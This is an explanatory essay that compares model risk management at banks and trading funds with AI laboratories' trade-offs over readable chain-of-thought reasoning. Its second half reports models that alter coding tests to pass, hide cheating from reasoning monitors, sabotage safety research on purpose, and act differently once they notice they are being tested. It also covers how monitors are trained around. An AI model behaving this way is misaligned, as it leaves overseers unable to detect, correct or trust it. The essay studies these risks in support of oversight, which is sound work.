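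The guidance covers banking organisations, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets, so it doesn't apply to hedge funds or proprietary trading firms that aren't part of a bank. It also excludes rules that always give the same output for the same input and have no statistical or economic theory behind them. At a large bank, a regression that forecasts the next price is a model under the guidance, but a trader's rule of thumb, such as buying after a 1 per cent rise, may not be.

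The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. A bank that used language models to invent trading strategies would have to choose its own controls for them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of such AI. They had not yet issued the request in July, when the consultancy CRA discussed it in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

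### What investors ask before they commit money

Before putting money into a fund, pension funds, endowments and other large investors usually send its managers a long questionnaire and then interview them, a process called due diligence. Many of the questions are not about how the model works. They ask who holds the assets, who audits the accounts, how quickly investors can get their money back, and how much of the track record comes from live trading rather than backtests.

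Other questions are harder to answer if the model is opaque. Investors want to know where the returns come from, who is losing the money that the fund makes, and what would cause a loss worse than any so far. They also ask how the fund would know that the strategy had stopped working, and what would happen if the person who built it left. A new quant could take over a short regression within weeks, but a fund that relies on one quant's feel for a neural network loses that knowledge when the quant leaves.

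A manager with an opaque model can answer some of these questions from the fund's positions and returns. If the network mostly holds cheap shares, comparing its returns with a public index of cheap shares will show this. The manager can then warn that the fund will lose money when cheap shares do badly, at least while the network keeps holding them.

### Defending a bad quarter

Suppose a fund has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and annual volatility of 10 per cent. It earns an average of 1.25 per cent a quarter above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. Then it loses 8 per cent in three months, and the clients want to know what happened.

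Without an explanation of the model, the manager can only argue from statistics. A quarter at least this bad should happen about once in eight years if the strategy still works, and about once in four and a half years if it has stopped working and now earns nothing on average. The loss is therefore only weak evidence that the strategy is broken. A client who was 80 per cent sure that the strategy worked should now be about 72 per cent sure.

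This defence is correct, but clients may find it hard to accept because the manager could repeat it after almost any loss. Even if the strategy had stopped working, it would take about 22 years of results, on average, to lower that client's confidence from 80 to 20 per cent.

A manager who can explain the model can say more about a loss. Suppose a fund whose rule is to hold cheap shares loses 8 per cent when a public index of cheap shares falls 12 per cent against the market. If the fund moves 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent move in that index, the index's fall accounts for 7.2 percentage points of the loss and leaves 0.8 unexplained. Clients can check the index themselves. They can also see that the fund did what it had promised, which rules out some worse possibilities, such as a software error or a trader who took secret bets.

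The manager of an opaque fund could produce the same sum from its positions. But if the network had moved into cheap shares only two months earlier, the manager couldn't explain why or say whether it would keep them. Neither manager knows whether cheap shares will recover.

Still, explaining the model can persuade clients to stay, and managers have a strong financial interest in keeping them. The earlier opaque and simple strategies earn an average of $90 million and $60 million a year on a $1 billion fund. If the manager charges 1 per cent of assets and 10 per cent of these profits, the fees are $19 million and $16 million, so the manager receives only $3 million of the extra $30 million. If nervous clients keep the opaque fund about 16 per cent smaller on average, the manager earns just as much from the simple one.

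A fund manager can therefore prefer the simple model for sound business reasons even when it earns clients less. A proprietary firm would keep the whole $30 million. Some clients may willingly accept lower returns from a fund they can understand, but they can't tell how much they are giving up unless the manager tells them what the opaque model would have earned.

### Rewarding good stories

Critics of the demand for explanations can argue that it favors people who are good at telling stories. A committee that approves only models with a convincing explanation may reject good models and approve bad ones.

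The harm done by requiring a story for every model depends on how much easier it is to find one for a model that works. Suppose a firm has 100 candidate models, of which 10 work. A statistical test passes half of the good models and 5 per cent of the bad ones, leaving 5 good models and an average of 4.5 bad ones. The committee then rejects any model without a story. If 60 per cent of the good models and 50 per cent of the bad ones have a story, 3 good models and about 2.3 bad ones remain. The share of models that work rises only from 53 to 57 per cent, and the firm loses 2 of its 5 good models.

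If only 20 per cent of the bad models had a story, the share would rise to 77 per cent. The firm would still lose the same 2 good models but have far fewer bad ones. Requiring quants to state the reason before they see the results, as Arnott and colleagues advise, should move a firm closer to this case. Published predictors with a risk-based explanation appear to last no longer than mined ones, which suggests that many stories in finance are closer to the first case.

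Wanting a good story for clients can also lead managers to favour opaque models. The AFM lists "AI-washing", misleading investors with false or exaggerated claims about AI, among the risks in capital markets. A fund might sell a plain regression as artificial intelligence because clients find that more exciting, which would give the manager a reason not to admit that the model is simple.

The criticism is strongest when an explanation is offered as proof that a model will make money. It has much less force when a supervisor asks about an order, because an algorithm that forecasts extremely well may still be manipulative, and its profits would not excuse the manipulation.

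Investors can also ask managers for claims that could turn out to be wrong. "Our model adapts to changing markets" is compatible with any result. Clients can check a claim such as "We will lose about 6 per cent if cheap shares fall 10 per cent against the market" the next time such a fall happens. A manager can make the same claim about an opaque model after studying its positions, but would then have to limit how far the model can change them.

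## What the trading case suggests about AI laboratories

AI laboratories may face the same choice as trading firms, between a more capable system and one that people can follow. The clearest case is the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes in something close to ordinary English before it answers a hard question. The network itself is as opaque as any used in trading, but its overseers can read these steps.

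### Why models write their reasoning down

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, so a network with 100 layers can take about 100 sequential steps per token. If it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in, it can start again from the bottom of the stack, so 1,000 tokens of working allow up to 100,000 sequential steps.

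Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that today's models have to write out some of their reasoning when a task needs enough steps. People can usually understand this reasoning because the models learned to write from human text. On easier tasks, models may still write out their reasoning, but they don't have to, and this tendency could disappear.

Overseers can use a second model, called a monitor, to read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious cases. Korbak and colleagues report that when models cheat or follow a malicious website's instructions, their reasoning often reveals it with phrases such as "Let's hack". A trading firm's log might show that an algorithm cancelled 500 orders, but not whether it was profiting from misleading others. A chain of thought can sometimes provide that kind of information. It can also leave things out,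 just as the stated reasons of Chen and colleagues' model didn't match the internal features behind its answers.

### How training makes the reasoning less informative

Laboratories train reasoning models by rewarding them for good answers. Suppose passing a coding test earns a reward of 1, and a model can either pass honestly 40 per cent of the time or always pass by altering the test. If the laboratory cancels the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, open cheating earns 0 and honest work averages 0.4. Cheating without mentioning it still earns 1, so training favours that. Davies and Bearman (2026) warn in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, drawing partly on work by Baker and colleagues (2025), that penalising what a model writes can teach it to hide bad intentions without changing its behaviour.

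OpenAI therefore tries not to supervise its models' reasoning at all. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that the company hid the chain of thought from users of its early reasoning model o1-preview to protect the text from pressure to look good. A secondary reason was to stop others from training their own models on it. Korbak, Carroll and Baker, also writing for OpenAI, call the rule against direct pressure an "ongoing commitment".

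Laboratories have broken such rules by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some of the automatic graders in OpenAI's training could see the reasoning of the models they were scoring. Anthropic made the same mistake in 8 per cent of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its Claude models.

Even a laboratory that keeps the rule can lose readable reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better initial training and some design changes let models do more without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. If so, a laboratory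 that wants to keep the reasoning readable may have to give up some capability.

### The monitorability tax

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider how well people can read and monitor a model's reasoning when they decide what to train and release. A developer might go back to an earlier version if a model becomes harder to monitor during training, or drop a new design whose reasoning people can't read. Korbak and colleagues would still consider giving up a little readability for a dramatic improvement in the model's behaviour.

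Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, use the term "monitorability tax" for what it costs a developer to keep its models monitorable, compared with the benefits to society. Researchers have measured parts of the cost, mostly in small models:

- *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. They still do worse than models that write, but take substantially fewer steps, so the tax here is paid in computing.
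- *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) trained three small models to reason more briefly. Their reasoning mostly became less faithful, but monitors could still mostly use it.
- *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and variable link between how capable models were and how easy they were to monitor. One small model that became highly monitorable lost a substantial amount of performance.
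- *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, through extra training.

The second result suggests that a laboratory could shorten a model's output considerably while keeping its reasoning readable. If reasoning makes up 80 per cent of the text a model produces, and training shortens that reasoning by 70 per cent, the total falls by 56 per cent. But results from small models can't show how much a leading laboratory would gain from a design that needs less text. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses such a design, called recurrent depth. It can make a model considerably more efficient, but part of the model's reasoning is not put into words. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the report.

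### A less readable model that OpenAI released

In September 2026 OpenAI released Astra and reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra writes less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. When researchers asked the model to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

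Astra also needs written reasoning less than Sol does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measured the length of the maths problems each model could solve in 50% of attempts without writing any working. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI released the model anyway because its other tests showed better behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The Dutch high-frequency firms made a similar argument when they asked the AFM to judge their algorithms by the orders they placed.

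OpenAI did put resources into oversight in another way. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company now monitors all of Astra's work with tools outside the company, "with significant compute cost". The company also promised not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well, but it didn't say what the limit is.

Other laboratories report similar trends. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic had raised concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible.

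None of these authors compares laboratories with trading firms. The comparison that follows is an inference from the facts on each side.

### Quick results about capability, slow results about harm

A high-frequency trading firm can do without an explanation of a model because it learns within weeks whether the model makes money. An AI laboratory learns just as quickly whether a new model scores better on tests and whether customers will pay for it, but much more slowly whether the model will do something rare and harmful.

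If an AI laboratory ran 54,000 test tasks and some kind of sabotage never occurred, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that such sabotage happens less than about once in 18,000 tasks. If customers ran ten million tasks a day, more than 500 of them could still involve it.

A language model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem backtests don't have because past share prices don't change when someone tests a strategy on them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at a higher one. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it tries to do what people want.

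An AI laboratory can quickly measure what it gains from an opaque model, as a high-frequency trading firm can, but it learns about the dangers slowly, as a slow fund learns whether its model works. Slow funds had good reason to ask for explanations, since their results came too late to show whether a model was sound. Laboratories have the same reason, but the results they get quickly all favour the more capable model.

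### Losses without a running total

A trading desk can stop a model after it loses $25,000 because every loss shows up in the same account almost immediately, though a sudden jump in prices can still push the loss past the limit. OpenAI's monitoring can also alert staff, who can halt a job. But nobody can add up the harm from a language model in the same way, and some of it falls on people outside the company.

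OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research. Overseers who saw only its actions would struggle to tell this from honest failure, so they would have no clear loss to cap. The model's written reasoning helps them detect such misbehaviour, much as profit and loss figures help a trading desk detect losses. Losing that reasoning would therefore be more like a desk losing its accounts than losing a helpful explanation of its trades.

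A laboratory can limit conspicuous harms fairly well, but not subtle ones such as sabotaged research. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions would be obvious enough for a monitor to flag without seeing any reasoning. Astra's actions were also easier to monitor than Sol's in ordinary conditions, but a monitor that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse on Astra.

### Who can refuse

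The senior managers who refused the UK hedge fund's best model had the power to say no and would have had to explain a large loss. RTS 6 also requires trading firms to have independent risk managers and a named approver.

OpenAI has begun to build something similar. It now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before they are widely used inside the company. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says that laboratories should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any major reinforcement-learning run, though it treats the rigorous safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power as an aspiration.

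The incentives to hold back a model still look weaker at a laboratory than at a fund. A laboratory manager who delays a model can expect blame for lost sales, while much of the harm from approving a bad one could fall on strangers. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. If nobody can reconstruct why a model acted, showing that the manager who approved it should have known better is harder. Pachocki wants safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce, which would give somebody outside the company the power to reject a model.

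### Customers who want cheaper answers

Clients were an important reason why Man Group delayed its system and JP Morgan returned to simpler models. An AI laboratory's customers mostly buy answers, and Fortune reports that many businesses are complaining about the cost of the most advanced models. These customers have some reason to prefer a cheaper model that writes less.

Showing customers a model's reasoning could make that reasoning less useful. Korbak and colleagues warn that a developer might come under pressure to train the reasoning to look safe, so they make no recommendation on whether to show it. A fund gains from a simple model partly because clients can check the explanation, whereas a laboratory may have to keep its most useful explanation from customers to protect it.

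Davies and Bearman list five things that developers should disclose, including outside access to the raw reasoning and the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss. None of the three leading laboratories reports all five, but each is reported by at least one of them. Disclosure is voluntary and the laboratories measure things differently, so supervisors and the public can't easily compare what they report. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies for more, including a published policy on how they trade performance against monitorability and verified figures on how many sequential steps their models can take without writing anything down.

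One critic, Redwood safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, said that Astra's reported design, if real, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that people on both sides of the argument had signed the 2025 paper. Its authors include Greenblatt and Pachocki.

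Davies and Bearman take the release as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough. But the press first reported the design only two days before the release, which left little time for criticism to change the decision, so the next models will be a better test.

### Rivals and small handicaps

A fund that refuses an opaque model and earns $7 million a year less can stay in business for decades. But a laboratory's handicap may grow over time, because laboratories increasingly use their models to build the next ones. Suppose readable reasoning makes each generation 10 per cent less useful for research than a rival's, and this handicap carries over in full to the next generation. After five generations, the laboratory's model would be 59 per cent as useful as the rival's.

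Delaney and colleagues call this a coordination problem. All developers might be better off if they all kept reasoning readable, but each may fear that the others won't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train reasoning to "look nice", but only "all else equal", a condition that may not hold when developers compete.

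The handicap could be smaller than 10 per cent, or negative. Researchers also use chains of thought to find faulty tests and to study how training changes a model, and Pachocki expects AI progress to depend more and more on confidence in monitoring. A laboratory that can follow its models' reasoning might therefore improve them faster. It would then have a reason to keep that reasoning readable even without a supervisor, much as a quant might keep a readable model because it is easier to repair.

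### Two readings of the trading evidence

A hopeful reading of the trading case is that firms give up performance when someone accountable can refuse a model, as BlackRock and the UK fund did. Laboratories have made similar but smaller sacrifices, such as OpenAI's rule against supervising the reasoning. But that rule may reduce performance only slightly, and hiding the reasoning also protects the company from imitators, so the rule is weak evidence that a laboratory would accept a large loss in performance.

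On the other reading, firms stop refusing to use an opaque model once it clearly performs better, as Man Group did after about two years. Astra seems to fit this pattern, since OpenAI knew the model was harder to monitor and released it based on its behaviour in tests.

Astra isn't a clear example, though. A trading firm that turns down a neural network can usually run a regression on the same data. OpenAI says it is quite confident that design changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and it is still looking for the cause. OpenAI may not have had an equally capable model with readable reasoning. Its alternatives may have been an earlier version or the previous model, which did worse on its alignment tests.

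The second reading fits the events of 2026 better. The differences between the two industries mostly make refusal harder for a laboratory. The hopeful reading would gain support if OpenAI published its limit and then held back a profitable model that crossed it.
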